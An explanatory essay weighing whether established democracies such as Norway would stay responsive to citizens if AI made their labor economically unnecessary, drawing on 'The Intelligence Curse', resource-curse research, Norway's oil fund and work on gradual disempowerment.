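# Would democracies like Norway stay responsive if AI replaced their citizens' labor?

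## The argument of "The Intelligence Curse" and Norway's place in it

The intelligence curse is a predicted effect of advanced AI on politics. Once machines can do most paid work better than people, governments and companies would lose much of their reason to invest in people, and citizens would lose the leverage their work gave them. Drago and Laine (2025) modeled the name of their online essay series, *The Intelligence Curse*, on the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse growth, government or democracy than others.

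Norway is the obvious country to test the prediction against. Oil made the Norwegian state very rich, and Norwegians kept voting governments in and out. UCLA Luskin's *Can Norway Keep Its Democratic Edge Amid Rising Inequality?*, a summary of the Berggruen Governance Index written ahead of the 2025 election, describes Norway as a standout exception to the resource curse, with democratic accountability that has stayed remarkably high. When Drago and Laine explained their idea on the Limitless Podcast, the host brought up Norway within nine minutes.

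Norway's example suggests that a state can draw a large income from oil and still answer to its citizens, so perhaps a state could draw its income from AI and do the same. Whether that follows depends on what Norwegians kept while the oil money came in. Responsiveness is how far government policy follows what citizens want. Accountability is citizens' ability to examine, punish and replace those who govern. A government can give its citizens material benefits without either, as when an absolute monarch hands out free houses.

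Drago and Laine adopt OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". A resource rent is what a natural resource earns beyond the cost of extracting it, where that cost includes a normal profit. If a barrel of oil sells for $70 and costs $30 to extract, the rent is $40. A rentier state is funded largely by such rents rather than by taxes on its people's work.

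Scholars dispute how strong the resource curse is. In *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, Torvik reports that resource-rich countries grew more slowly on average over four decades, but he finds the variation among them more interesting. Nigeria and Venezuela did badly, while Norway and Botswana did well.

### Money and power

Drago and Laine worked in the same office building when OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Laine was writing an essay, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, which argues that AI that can replace labor makes factories, data centers and other non-human means of production more important, and so gives society less incentive to care about humans. Drago had noticed a similarity to the politics of oil. In January 2025 he published a first version of the idea as *The Intelligence Curse*, which his joint series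 with Laine replaced that April. He later co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs.

"The Intelligence Curse" starts with "powerful actors," its term for states, corporations and bureaucracies with enough resources to shape other people's lives. It argues that these actors look after ordinary people because ordinary people bring in money, as taxes or profits, and affect who holds power, by voting or by threatening to revolt.

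The argument is mostly about money. A government can tax only what people produce, so raising rates brings in only so much, and after that it needs a more productive population to collect more. That gives officials a selfish reason to build schools and roads, keep the courts honest, let information move freely and even pay for a safety net, since people with something to fall back on take more risks. People who produce something valuable can also bargain. "The Intelligence Curse" gives the example of a Silicon Valley company that does its engineers' laundry, which may keep them from leaving for a competitor even though no one expects it to multiply revenue.

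Oil breaks this link because its owners need only wells, trucks, a port and a fairly small number of people to run them, and money spent on educating anyone else earns the treasury nothing. Drago and Laine cite the Democratic Republic of the Congo as a warning. It has untapped minerals worth more than $24 trillion, yet almost three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This isn't their best example, because unmined minerals earn no rent, and the World Bank passage they quote blames the country's misery on conflict, upheaval and authoritarian rule.

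Drago and Laine argue that AI could put any state in the position of one that owns oil. They expect large companies to stop hiring junior staff, then replace employees layer by layer until only the executives remain, and perhaps replace them too. As wages disappeared, so would the taxes on them, and the state would come to depend on the firms that sell or use AI. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average state's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would see a shift from the OECD pattern toward budgets like Norway's and Saudi Arabia's as a sign that the curse was taking hold.

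Spending on people would then stop paying for itself. Parents may well still want human teachers for their children, but "The Intelligence Curse" argues that no one would have a reason to fund schools, because the pupils would never earn a taxable wage. It makes the same argument about infrastructure, welfare and stable government. A state that taxed its AI companies to give everyone a basic income would also risk falling behind states that did not.

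AI would weaken citizens' power over their government but not remove it, because they could still vote. People with no income struggle to press demands, and a ruler whose soldiers and officials are machines no longer needs human ones to cooperate.

A ruler who cares only about revenue won't pay for people who bring none in, but an elected politician may, because those people can vote him out. Gus Docker of the Future of Life Institute raised a version of this point with Drago in an interview that now appears as The Cognitive Revolution's *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*. Docker asked why society couldn't support everyone the way it supports pensioners, whom it protects even though they produce little and draw on everyone else. Drago answered that pensioners first spend forty years working and paying into the system, and that retired Americans fared far worse before the New Deal of the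 1930s, which came amid mass unrest by workers using their bargaining power. He fears a world in which everyone is a pensioner for life and depends on the result of the next election.

Drago's history helps explain how old people got their pensions, but it explains less well why they keep them. Retirees can't go on strike, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions. The strongest reply on Drago's side is that workers defend pensions too, partly because they expect to be old one day. In an economy without workers, retirees would lose that support and have to rely on their votes.

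### How far AI resembles oil

Drago and Laine liken AI to oil in who controls it and who gets paid. Both take immense capital to exploit, tend to end up in few hands, and can fund a government without much help from the population. Drago and Laine also list differences, which they think mostly make AI worse than oil.

A ruler who expects oil to run out, or customers to move to cleaner energy, has a reason to develop his people's skills. "The Intelligence Curse" gives the example of Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 plan, which courts businesses of every size. Drago allows that computing capacity or energy could run short for a time, but he expects computing to keep getting cheaper and sees nothing that would force a state to stop relying on AI. AI also keeps improving, while oil does not. Oil provides only income, so a government that lives on it still needs people to staff its ministries and security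 forces, and those people can refuse, whereas AI could also do their jobs.

An early reader of Drago's essay disputed the comparison between AI and a natural resource. Oil is already in the ground, the reader argued, and its owner knows roughly what it is worth. The owner of an AI model can't live off rents in the same way, because rivals are always trying to build a stronger or cheaper model and the owner must put everything it has into staying ahead. The reader did not find this reassuring, since a company living off rents might at least ignore an ordinary person's potato field, while a company fighting for survival would have a use for the land.

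Drago responded to doubts about the comparison by saying that the incentives are similar and that he does not expect AI to behave literally like a resource. On the Limitless Podcast, he similarly described the resource curse as an analogy and not the only evidence for his view.

For states, the reply holds up fairly well. If competition squeezed AI developers' profits to almost nothing, other companies would get cheap machine labor, and the gains would go to them or to the owners of land, power plants and chip factories. Wages would still dwindle, and so would the taxes on them. The objection does more harm to another expectation in "The Intelligence Curse", that AI developers will become "the new rentiers" and that governments will live on taxing them. A finance minister facing dozens of AI firms with thin margins would have no single source of revenue to control. The minister would have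 to look for revenue and bargain with the people who have it. Such bargaining is how taxation is supposed to keep governments honest, but here it would be with owners rather than workers.

Geography also undermines the comparison. Norway's oil lay under its own seabed, whereas control of AI, according to Drago and Laine, will probably sit with a few developers and the states where they reside. A democracy with no such company could lose its wage taxes and collect little rent in exchange, a situation Norway has never faced.

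### Norway in the two versions

Drago first mentions Norway in January 2025, alongside Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, as a state that earns most of its income from resources and not from what its citizens produce. In most rentier states, he writes, the result is abject poverty for all but the few who control the rents. In a footnote, he promises a later essay on the generous exceptions and hints that Oman's model won't be a solution to the intelligence curse, but Norway's might be. Near the end, he adds that people in healthy democracies could vote their way out of the curse, though he thinks their governments are not ready.

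The April text still lists rentier states, but "most" has become "many", and there is now a passage on Norway. The central chapter of The Intelligence Curse credits the country with a "resource miracle", achieved through "excellent governance alone". As evidence, it cites Norway's sovereign wealth fund of over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian, its world's second-highest score on the Human Development Index, and its regular place among the happiest countries. These figures measure how well Norwegians live, but not how closely policy follows what they want. That responsiveness is harder to keep than high living standards once a government no longer needs its people's work.

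Norway also fits awkwardly on the list of rentier states in "The Intelligence Curse", which defines them as states that rely predominantly on rents. By the paper's own figures, Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and so about 70% from other sources.

Drago and Laine praise Norway but warn against counting on its example. Norway had a strong democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil. They quote Steinar Holden, a Norwegian economist and former adviser to the finance ministry, who says it is hard to say whether countries in a different position could copy it. Few states are as democratic, well run or free of corruption as Norway. They call Norway's path "narrow and ever-shrinking" because freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row.

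The difficulty of following Norway's path is a good reason to doubt that Nigeria can become like Norway before AGI arrives. It is a weaker reason to doubt that Denmark or New Zealand would stay responsive to their citizens, because they already have strong democratic institutions, as Norway did when it found oil. For established democracies, the more important question is whether those institutions would keep governments responsive once citizens' labor has lost its value.

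### Two ways out, and a program

Drago and Laine accept that a country can break the resource curse in two ways. It can have institutions strong enough to manage resource revenue for the public good, as Norway did, or it can diversify into industries that need many people, which gives the state a reason to care about them again. AI makes diversifying less reliable, since it would compete with people for work in the new industries too.

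"The Intelligence Curse" also considers revolt. Some autocrats, notably in Oman, built welfare states because they feared an uprising. The paper doesn't count this as breaking the curse, because the ruler's incentives haven't changed and he can return to repression whenever the danger passes. The podcast used the term more loosely, including Oman with Norway as a state that "broke the curse". The paper also expects AI surveillance and cheap armed drones to make uprisings much easier to spot and crush. It concludes that democracy is probably a precondition for escaping the intelligence curse.

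The Intelligence Curse groups its remedies under the headings avert, diffuse and democratize. Averting means building defenses against engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and rogue AI, partly for their own sake and partly because a catastrophe would give governments an excuse to put all AI under central control. Diffusing means favoring tools that make workers more productive over systems that replace them, so that people stay economically necessary for longer. The paper's estimate in April 2025 was that this could add at least a few years. The hope after that is for AI agents that each serve one person and earn that person an income, which the state could tax much as it taxes wages now. The paper also proposes forbidding AI systems to own assets or sit on company boards. Its co-author Drago has a stake in this part of the program, since his company aims to build AI that leaves users in control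 of their own data.

Of the proposals in "The Intelligence Curse", those for democratizing are closest to what Norway already does. Drago and Laine want tighter rules on campaign money and corruption, a more competent civil service, and courts and legislatures fast enough to keep up with an executive that uses AI. They want governments to prepare now for a time when many people bring in no revenue. One option is a public wealth fund that holds stakes in highly automated companies and must pay a set percentage directly to citizens. Another is a constitutional duty to meet everyone's basic needs.

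Drago and Laine write that "institutional solutions alone won't be stable", because the incentives may take effect while people are still building the institutions and would persist afterward. They therefore also want to keep humans economically useful. But someone has to pass the laws, and for that they rely on democratic institutions, which they doubt will hold on their own. In the same chapter, they say that a stable and effective democracy can override the interests of capital and let voters put their own goals ahead of those of their elites.

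## The case that established democracies would stay responsive

Some people think voters in an established democracy could keep overriding their elites even without jobs. One of them argued this in the comments under *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and its risks. Another commenter had argued that democracy exists mainly because states need people to do skilled work and fight wars, and that those with money and power would discard most people once that need ended. The first commenter thought this might explain how democracies arose and what goes wrong in poor countries, but doubted that it applied where there was enough to make everyone fairly rich.

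The commenter imagined a Norway whose resource rent had surged to 95% of GDP. They wrote that this country might not share the money equally, but that its poorest tenth would live better than the richest tenth of any major Western country today, and that it would remain a democracy. Wages could make up only a small share of national income in such a country, so it is a useful stand-in for an economy run by AI.

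It is also far from the real Norway. According to the New Left Review, petroleum makes up almost a quarter of Norwegian GDP. No country may ever have reached 95%. In the data Masi and Ricciuti compiled for *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (2019), the highest share of GDP from resource rents is about 83%.

The commenter was optimistic mainly because wealth makes coups less tempting. A faction that tries to seize the state risks prison or death for a larger share of the country's wealth. That share can decide whether a family eats when most people are poor, but it adds little that anyone still wants when even the losers of an election live in luxury.

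Another participant answered that factions also seize power because they fear what their rivals would do with it. Wealth does not reduce that fear, and AI could make it easier to act on, since a government with automated forces would not have to worry about revolts or sabotaged supply lines. The objection is a good one, because much political conflict is about religion, nationality or old grievances, and no one has shown that such conflicts fade as incomes rise.

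Another hope in the same thread was that some of the people who controlled the wealth would be at least slightly altruistic, since supporting everyone else might cost them a millionth of their fortune. That may be true, but this support would be charity, and the people who depended on it couldn't vote the donors out.

### Why rich democracies have lasted

In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, the Princeton political scientist Boix (2021) adds history to the argument about coups. He starts from the premise that democracy lasts only while the losers of an election accept the result. The rich have the most to fear from a majority that can raise their taxes. But an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many, so the wealthy should tolerate taxes more easily as a country grows richer.

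Boix counts 69 cases between 1800 and 2007 in which a democracy became a dictatorship. Half happened in countries with an income per head below $2,500, a third in countries between $2,500 and $5,000, and none in countries above $10,000.

The count stops in 2007, and later events make it less reassuring. V-Dem, a Swedish institute that rates the world's political systems, has since classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy, even though the country's income is well above $10,000 per head. Hungary's elected government tilted the courts, the press and the election rules in its own favor, without a coup. Wealth may protect democracies better against coups than against elected governments that weaken them.

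Boix considers an economy in which no one works and the owners of capital collect all the returns. He expects average income in advanced economies to rise and its distribution to become extremely unequal, but he still thinks a full democratic crisis in these countries is unlikely. He bases this partly on research covering every sovereign country since 1900, which found that a high level of development cancels the destabilizing effect of inequality.

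The other part is what he calls re-equilibration. Politicians who fear losing the next election respond to whatever is hurting voters, whether by retraining workers, redistributing income or blocking a technology outright. If the response works, it calms the conflict that might have brought democracy down. This mechanism requires people to have votes but not jobs, which makes it the strongest part of the case against Drago and Laine.

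In Boix's view, established democracies would stay responsive only if the shock is not too large or abrupt and politicians still answer to the public rather than to donors. He notes that the richest 0.01% of American households supplied 10% to 15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s and 40% in 2012. Companies that need few workers would also have less reason to support public schools and health care, which they now tolerate partly because they hire the people who use them. In *Democratic capitalism at the crossroads*, a 2022 summary of his book on the subject, Boix doubts that automation would automatically endanger democracy but warns that policymakers may become less accountable to voters. A country could therefore keep holding elections and still become much less responsive.

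The Norwegian example conflicts with one of Boix's arguments, that digital assets may help democracy because their owners can move them abroad. He thinks people who can escape a tax have less reason to overthrow the government that levies it. But a government that can't tax the owners can't do much for everyone else. Norway could tax oil companies heavily because they couldn't move the oil fields abroad.

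### How Norway handled its oil

Norwegians were arguing about who should profit from their natural resources long before they found oil. According to the Norwegian Government's *Henry George Lecture at St. Johns University*, foreigners owned three quarters of the waterfalls that industry had developed for power in 1906. Some politicians wanted national control, while others thought this was madness and would scare investors away.

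*Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2011) explains that when oil production began in 1973, Norway already had a free press, impartial courts and enough educated people to staff a regulator, besides its democracy and civil service. Proportional representation gave many parties a say in how to spend the money, and a government that ignored them could lose a vote of confidence. Norway was poorer than Denmark and Sweden, measured by GDP per head, until the early 1980s.

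In the early 1970s, Norwegian politicians agreed on principles for the new oil industry, which became known as the "Ten Commandments". These included national control of all offshore activity, a state-owned oil company and the growth of Norwegian industry around the oil. The state took its share through that company, Statoil, and through taxes. The marginal tax rate on petroleum profits is now 78%.

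In 1990 parliament set up the oil fund, which received its first deposit in 1996. All the state's petroleum income goes into it, and parliament decides each year how much to move into the ordinary budget. Under a guideline from 2001, the transfer should normally match the fund's expected long-run real return, so that the government spends the earnings but not the capital. The government first estimated that return at 4% and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. On the $1.7 trillion that Drago and Laine cite, 3% is about $51 billion a year, or roughly $9,000 per Norwegian.

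Politicians have mostly kept to the rule even though no outside force makes them, and Mehlum and colleagues give two reasons why. First, Norway changed cabinets 15 times between 1970 and 2011, and 13 of those changes moved power between the social democrats and the center-right. Politicians who expected to soon be out of office had reason to write rules that their opponents would keep. Second, Norway adopted an inflation target on the same day it announced the spending rule. If the government overspends and the economy overheats, the central bank raises interest rates, and families with mortgages know to blame the government.

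Mehlum and colleagues also explain why voters would want the money spent on public services. In a country with a flat income tax, a voter who earns half the average income pays half the average tax. If an oil windfall brought in $100 per person, a tax cut would give her $50, while services open to everyone would be worth $100 to her. A few very high incomes pull up the average, so most voters earn less than it and should prefer the services. Norway's welfare spending did grow as a share of GDP after the oil came, though the economists present this as a first look and not as a test.

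This argument doesn't require the voter to work. In an automated economy, the typical voter's income would probably fall even further below the average, which would give her a stronger reason to vote for redistribution. The argument is the best available explanation for why the imagined Norway might share its 95%, but it assumes that parties still compete for her vote and that the winning party can collect the money.

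Steinar Holden's doubt that other countries could copy Norway applies particularly to its fund. Mehlum and colleagues think the fund works because most Norwegians prefer services to tax cuts, care about future generations and trust the government to look after the money. They write that all three conditions fail in many poor countries. People in some rich democracies might not trust their government with the money either.

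### What happened in other countries

Researchers have tried to find out whether good institutions protect other countries too. One of the best-known studies, Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, is about economic growth and not about democracy. It compares 87 countries and scores their institutions from 0 to 1, with higher scores for less corruption and safer property rights. As Torvik reports the result, the effect of resource wealth on growth is

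−14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality.

Resources greatly reduce growth in countries with the worst institutions and slightly increase it in those with the best, where the estimated effect is 1.06. The effect is zero at an institutional quality score of about 0.93, which 15 of the 87 countries exceeded. When the economists left out Africa, the estimate of how much institutions help fell to 11.01 and was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. Even the estimate that includes Africa would show only that well-run countries can grow on oil, which a government can manage while ignoring its citizens.

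Masi and Ricciuti looked directly at democracy in 12 developing countries after the year in which each country's oil discoveries peaked. They compared each country with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of countries that had not reached such a peak and whose democracy scores had previously followed a similar path. If the country's score then fell below the control's, they attributed the gap to oil.

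On average, democracy ended up 8% lower than in the doubles. Cameroon did much worse, and 25 years after its peak it was about nine points below its double on a 21-point scale. Brazil fell behind at first but caught up within about ten years. Only India and Colombia had been solidly democratic beforehand, and Masi and Ricciuti could not distinguish the later gap from chance in either country.

This is the closest thing to direct evidence that an existing democracy withstands oil, and it rests on two countries, neither of them rich. India's double was about half Japan and more than two fifths Costa Rica. The double's income per head was over five times India's, so it is hard to be confident what India would have looked like without oil. Norway and Britain were not in the sample.

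Masi and Ricciuti's explanation also fits AI poorly. They suggest that when discoveries begin to decline, rulers tighten their control over what is left, unless democratic institutions stop them. Drago and Laine expect AI to keep improving, so the rulers they describe would control a growing resource, not a shrinking one.

Other scholars doubt that oil harms democracy at all. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, found no systematic resource curse in data going back to 1800. They compared each country with its own past rather than with its neighbors, which may differ from it in ways unrelated to oil.

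Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross, a political scientist at UCLA, answered them in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). Using the same data, Andersen and Ross agreed that there was no clear curse before the 1970s but found a strong one from about 1980. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalized the industry or forced better terms, and the money began to reach rulers. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those that produced at least $100 of it per person a year. At a threshold of $500, the difference was fivefold.

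Andersen and Ross have the stronger argument, because during most of the two centuries that Haber and Menaldo's data cover, hardly any government had oil money to misuse. But both sides were arguing about whether oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democracies. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, likewise concludes that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. That finding applies to countries like Saudi Arabia, and we can infer little from it about democracies like Denmark.

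Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, found that in countries that had not been rich in resources before, major discoveries since 1950 raised income and education and reduced infant deaths, but also weakened democratic institutions. These results are averages, so they don't show how established democracies fared. But they show that people can become richer, healthier and better educated while losing political power, and a comfortable society without work would have to avoid that outcome.

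### One out of one

The LessWrong commenter also said that 100% of the countries that were already rich democracies when they got rich from natural resources had stayed democratic, but admitted that there was only one such country and that its resource rent was far below 95% of GDP.

Like Norway, the Netherlands, Britain and Canada were democracies before they became significant oil or gas producers, and they have remained so. The Netherlands found a huge gas field at Groningen in 1959, Britain began pumping North Sea oil in the 1970s, and Canada was already a significant oil producer by 1960, by Andersen and Ross's measure. But none of their national governments came to depend on oil or gas as Norway's did, so these three cases are weaker evidence about a state that no longer needs to tax wages.

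Venezuela, the obvious case on the other side, held competitive elections for four decades after 1958 before Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro dismantled the checks on their power. The commenter could fairly exclude it because it was a major oil producer before it was a stable democracy, but it still shows that decades of elections don't guarantee that an oil-funded democracy will last. Torvik describes two ways in which it differed from Norway. After accounting for resource depletion, Venezuela saved −1.8% of its national income between 1972 and 2000, while Norway saved 17%. Venezuela also has a presidential system, and one study found that resource wealth slows growth in presidential democracies but not in parliamentary ones.

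One reader of "The Intelligence Curse" objected to such a comparison, arguing that Norway and the Congo have too little in common and that the textbook account doesn't prove good institutions alone saved Norway. The objection has some merit, because Norway also had offshore wells that no rebel group could loot, an existing shipping industry and the chance to learn from other countries' mistakes.

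Drago answered with the work of the political scientist Terry Karl, whose 1997 book *The Paradox of Plenty* took Venezuela as its main case. Karl argues that how a state gets its money shapes what kind of state it becomes. A government funded by oil never has to build the offices and habits that come with taxing its people, so oil states become similar even when their cultures and histories differ. This gives Drago a mechanism that doesn't depend on comparing two countries.

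But Karl makes an exception for countries that had done significant state building before the exports began. Norway had done so, as has every established democracy that AI might now enrich. The theory Drago uses to explain the curse therefore gives his critics a reason to think these countries would escape it.

The exception may not be permanent. Karl also writes that economies and institutions keep changing each other, and that how a country earns its living gradually transforms its politics. A strong state might resist this change for decades and then weaken. Her argument is mainly about a state's capacity to guide development, which a state can use against its citizens as well as for them.

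### Where half the money went

The Norwegian state also collected less of the country's oil wealth than its reputation suggests. It meant to collect the whole resource rent, but Mork (2022) estimates in *The Long Norwegian Boom* that about half went to the private sector between 2000 and 2019.

Some of the money that the state had expected to collect as oil tax went instead to the oil companies' suppliers and their employees. Investment in oil and gas more than doubled from 1999 to 2013, and the companies strongly preferred Norwegian suppliers. They bid up the price of everything from drilling equipment to legal advice and catering, then deducted the higher bills from their taxable profits.

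Mork sees the effect by comparing Norway's non-oil economy with Sweden's. The two produced about the same amount per person throughout after adjusting for prices, but at current prices Norway was 38% ahead in 2009. Norway's hourly wages rose from 88% of the Swedish level in 1993 to 110% in 2009–10, with no matching gain in productivity.

This result is sobering for anyone who hopes to tax AI companies and share out the proceeds. One of the world's best-run governments collected only about half of what it set out to, even though the oil deposits couldn't be moved abroad. Ordinary Norwegians still got a good part of the rest through higher wages, because the oil boom increased demand for their work.

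## The case that Norway does not test the loss of citizens' labor

Norwegians kept working while the oil money came in. Oil gave their government a second income, but the government still needed people to teach, nurse, pay taxes, staff ministries and serve in the armed forces. AGI could remove all of these needs. If citizens have influence because the state needs them, the fact that Norway's democracy survived a windfall doesn't show that a democracy can survive once its people's work has lost its value. Drago and Laine draw the same contrast between oil and AI in The Intelligence Curse.

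### What the Norwegian state needs from its people

Norway's central government took in 2,290 billion kroner in 2025, according to Statistics Norway's *Central government revenue and expenditure*. About 29% of that, or 664 billion, was net cash flow from petroleum. This fits Drago and Laine's figure of about 30%, but not their description of Norway as living mostly on resources. The share changes with oil and gas prices and was about 39% in 2023. Workers and their employers paid 471 billion in National Insurance contributions in 2025, or 21% of revenue, on top of the income tax on wages.

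A broader count of government revenue makes Norway look more like a rentier state. Statistics Norway's *General government revenue and expenditure* covers the whole public sector, including local government and the oil fund. In 2024, income taxes on petroleum and returns on public property, such as the fund's shares, made up 41% of revenue.

Some of the tax on wages also starts out as oil money. The government expects to spend 579 billion kroner from the fund in 2026, according to Solsvik's *Norway raises oil gas revenue forecast to 78 billion for 2026*. That is about a quarter of the state budget, and some of it pays teachers and nurses, who then pay tax on their salaries. Statistics Norway's *High and declining surplus* reports that taxes outside petroleum fell from an average of 44.3% of mainland GDP (which excludes the oil and gas industry) in 2000–2009 to just over 40% in 2025. Norway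 has become a little less dependent on its taxpayers, though they still provide most of its revenue.

Norway still depends heavily on its citizens' work. Public employers spent 683 billion kroner on their staff in 2024, and the armed forces draft both men and women. The Norwegian government's *Revised National Budget* of May 2026 put employment growth at 0.7% in 2025 and forecast 0.6% for 2026 and 0.4% for 2027.

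A made-up example shows what would change. Suppose a state collects 100 units of revenue a year, 30 from oil and 70 from everything else. A general strike threatens most of the 70, because people without wages pay no income tax and buy less, and idle companies make no profit. Now suppose that automated firms pay 95 of the 100. The same strike threatens 5 at most. (The imagined Norway with a 95% resource rent was about a share of GDP, and its author didn't say whether anyone still worked.)

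The example leaves out the oil fund, which would let the real Norway survive a long strike financially. At the end of 2024 the fund held about 19,800 billion kroner, according to Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues* (2025). That is nearly eight times what the public sector spent that year. The government could therefore manage for years without its citizens' taxes, but a general strike would still be a disaster because hospitals, ports and power stations would stop without workers.

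The share of revenue from oil is therefore a poor measure of citizens' leverage, although Drago and Laine treat it as a warning sign. A country could get as large a share of its revenue from oil as Norway does and still need nearly everyone to work.

### Whether old institutions would hold

An established democracy also has courts, parties and a habit of accepting election results, and these needn't disappear along with people's jobs. AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel is pessimistic about democracy's future in his essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021). States have existed for about 5,000 years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two centuries. That isn't long for a social trend, since ancient Greek democracy and Europe's witch hunts each lasted about two centuries.

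Garfinkel takes his explanation for democracy's recent success from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They argue that landowners have a lot to fear from poor voters, who can divide up an estate and go on farming it. Factory owners have less to fear, because a factory is harder to divide and they can threaten to build the next one abroad. They also benefit from the schools that voters want, because they later hire the people who attended them. And they have more to lose by refusing people the vote, since unrest can interrupt their supplies and the state needs ordinary men for its armies.

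Automation would reverse much of this. Most people would live on welfare payments while the rich lived on investments, so voters might demand far more redistribution. The rich would no longer gain from schools or fear strikes.

Garfinkel estimated about a four-in-five chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a much smaller share of people will live in democracies. One reader replied that some trends have lasted far longer than two centuries, and that Garfinkel should stay closer to even odds until someone had counted such trends. The reader had a point, since the historical pattern alone is weak evidence. The economic theory is more useful, but it mainly explains why elites first let other people vote, which Norway's elites did long ago.

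In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) separates why democracies arise from why they last. He thinks they have lasted because they tend to grow faster than dictatorships, win more wars and make better use of information. Automation could erode each advantage. AI might, for example, let a dictator process the mass of information that Soviet planners couldn't. But these are advantages over rival countries, and they don't explain why a Norwegian prime minister who loses an election leaves office.

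Von Knebel also cites research that makes the record of rich democracies less reassuring. Economic development helps keep a democracy from starting to decline, but does not protect it once the decline has begun. Only about a fifth of the democracies that start to decline avoid a breakdown.

He also notes that most European countries introduced universal suffrage around major wars, when governments needed soldiers. But Norway gave men the vote in 1898 and women the vote on equal terms in 1913, both in peacetime. The state's need for soldiers can't be the whole reason Norwegians have political rights, so they might keep those rights even if the state stopped needing soldiers.

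Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a better account of how a working democracy might decay. They argue that elections are only the visible part of what makes states serve their citizens. The state's need for people's cooperation may matter more, and AI could reduce that need in three areas:

- **Taxes.** Like Drago and Laine, they expect a government that lives on AI profits to invest less in people. It would also lose less by cutting back their rights.
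- **Security forces.** Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a government can't afford to badly mistreat the population they come from. Automated forces would remove both limits.
- **Law.** People now write, interpret and enforce the law, and they use judgment in doing so. If AI systems took over this work, the law could become too complicated for citizens to use or challenge.

Elections could continue throughout. Politicians would still make the decisions in name, but they might rely on AI systems to work out which laws to pass and even what the existing law is.

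The danger to the law may be the easiest to fix. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, suggests in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025) that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests. That AI could explain a thousand-page bill to them. Governments' lower dependence on taxes is a more serious danger, but voters can remove a government that neglects them.

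Automated security forces are the greatest danger, because they could make it impossible to remove the government. A Norwegian prime minister who ignored an election result today would need thousands of officers and officials to cooperate. With automated forces, the few people who control the machines might be enough.

A forum post, *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, applies the same reasoning to civic groups, the rule of law and well-organized parties, which political scientists describe as a "protective belt" around democracy. It warns against assuming that institutions from the industrial age will work the same way when power is distributed very differently. A trade union whose members have no jobs can't shut down a port by striking, although it can still hold meetings and endorse candidates.

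### Inertia against competition

Drago and Laine concede in The Intelligence Curse that cultures, governments and institutions have "lots of inertia", but they expect incentives to outweigh it in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that societies change their values when they change how they produce things. Nearly all farming societies became hierarchical, for example, while industrial states needed educated workers and enough freedom for scientists and entrepreneurs.

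Their other source, *Anarchy as Architect* (2024) by MacInnes and colleagues, explains how competition between states could force such a change. A new technology makes new kinds of society possible, but only those that can compete with their rivals survive. If the technology gives an advantage to states that treat people badly, other states may have to copy them or lose.

Bronze made effective weapons but was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. By this logic, AI would be like bronze if only a few could afford the computing power, and more like iron if everyone could. But cheap AI would not make human labor valuable again.

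Competition between states could destroy democracy only if treating citizens well cost a state enough to put it at a real disadvantage. Norway's spending suggests that states can do a lot for their citizens before that happens. In 2024 its public sector spent 962 billion kroner on social protection and 115 billion on defense, according to Statistics Norway. A state built purely to compete would not spend eight times as much on pensions and benefits as on defense. Norway can do so partly because it has allies. If AI made countries much richer, keeping everyone comfortable might take a smaller share of their income.

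Drago and Laine answer that neither competition nor greed has a natural stopping point, and that tensions between states have risen despite record wealth. Norway's own defense spending grew by two thirds between 2020 and 2024. But while rivals might defeat a country that insists on human soldiers and officials when their own AI systems are faster and cheaper, they are unlikely to defeat one because it pays pensions. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of competitive pressure on defense and administration. Even if competition does not force democracies to cut welfare, it may therefore push them to replace the soldiers and officials who could refuse an unlawful order.

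### Votes without work

Pensioners seem to show that people can keep political power after they stop working. In 2024, Norway spent 347 billion kroner on retirement pensions and 249 billion on education. A government that cared only about future tax revenue would be unlikely to spend more on pensions than on education.

In a fully automated country, pensioners would lose the workers who now defend their pensions but gain other allies, because nearly everyone would depend on the same payments. A party that promised to cut those payments would have trouble winning an election. One commenter on Davidson's post argued that old people's influence mostly fades well before they die, as they leave work and lose touch with those who shape culture and hold power. That may be true of many individuals, but it doesn't explain why governments keep paying their pensions.

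Retired people's votes count, so a voter doesn't need a job. But their votes count because working people run the polling stations, hear any legal challenges and obey the new government. No country has reached the point where the state needs no one's work, so the comparison with pensioners can't show what would happen to elections then.

Voters could also act before they lose their leverage. Davidson argues that people will be able to watch a gradual loss of power and respond to it better than they could today. Norway's politicians agreed on principles for oil in the early 1970s, before most of the money arrived. By late 2026 AI had not displaced workers on a large scale in Norway or other rich countries. Some studies had found fewer jobs for young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, while others found no clear effect.

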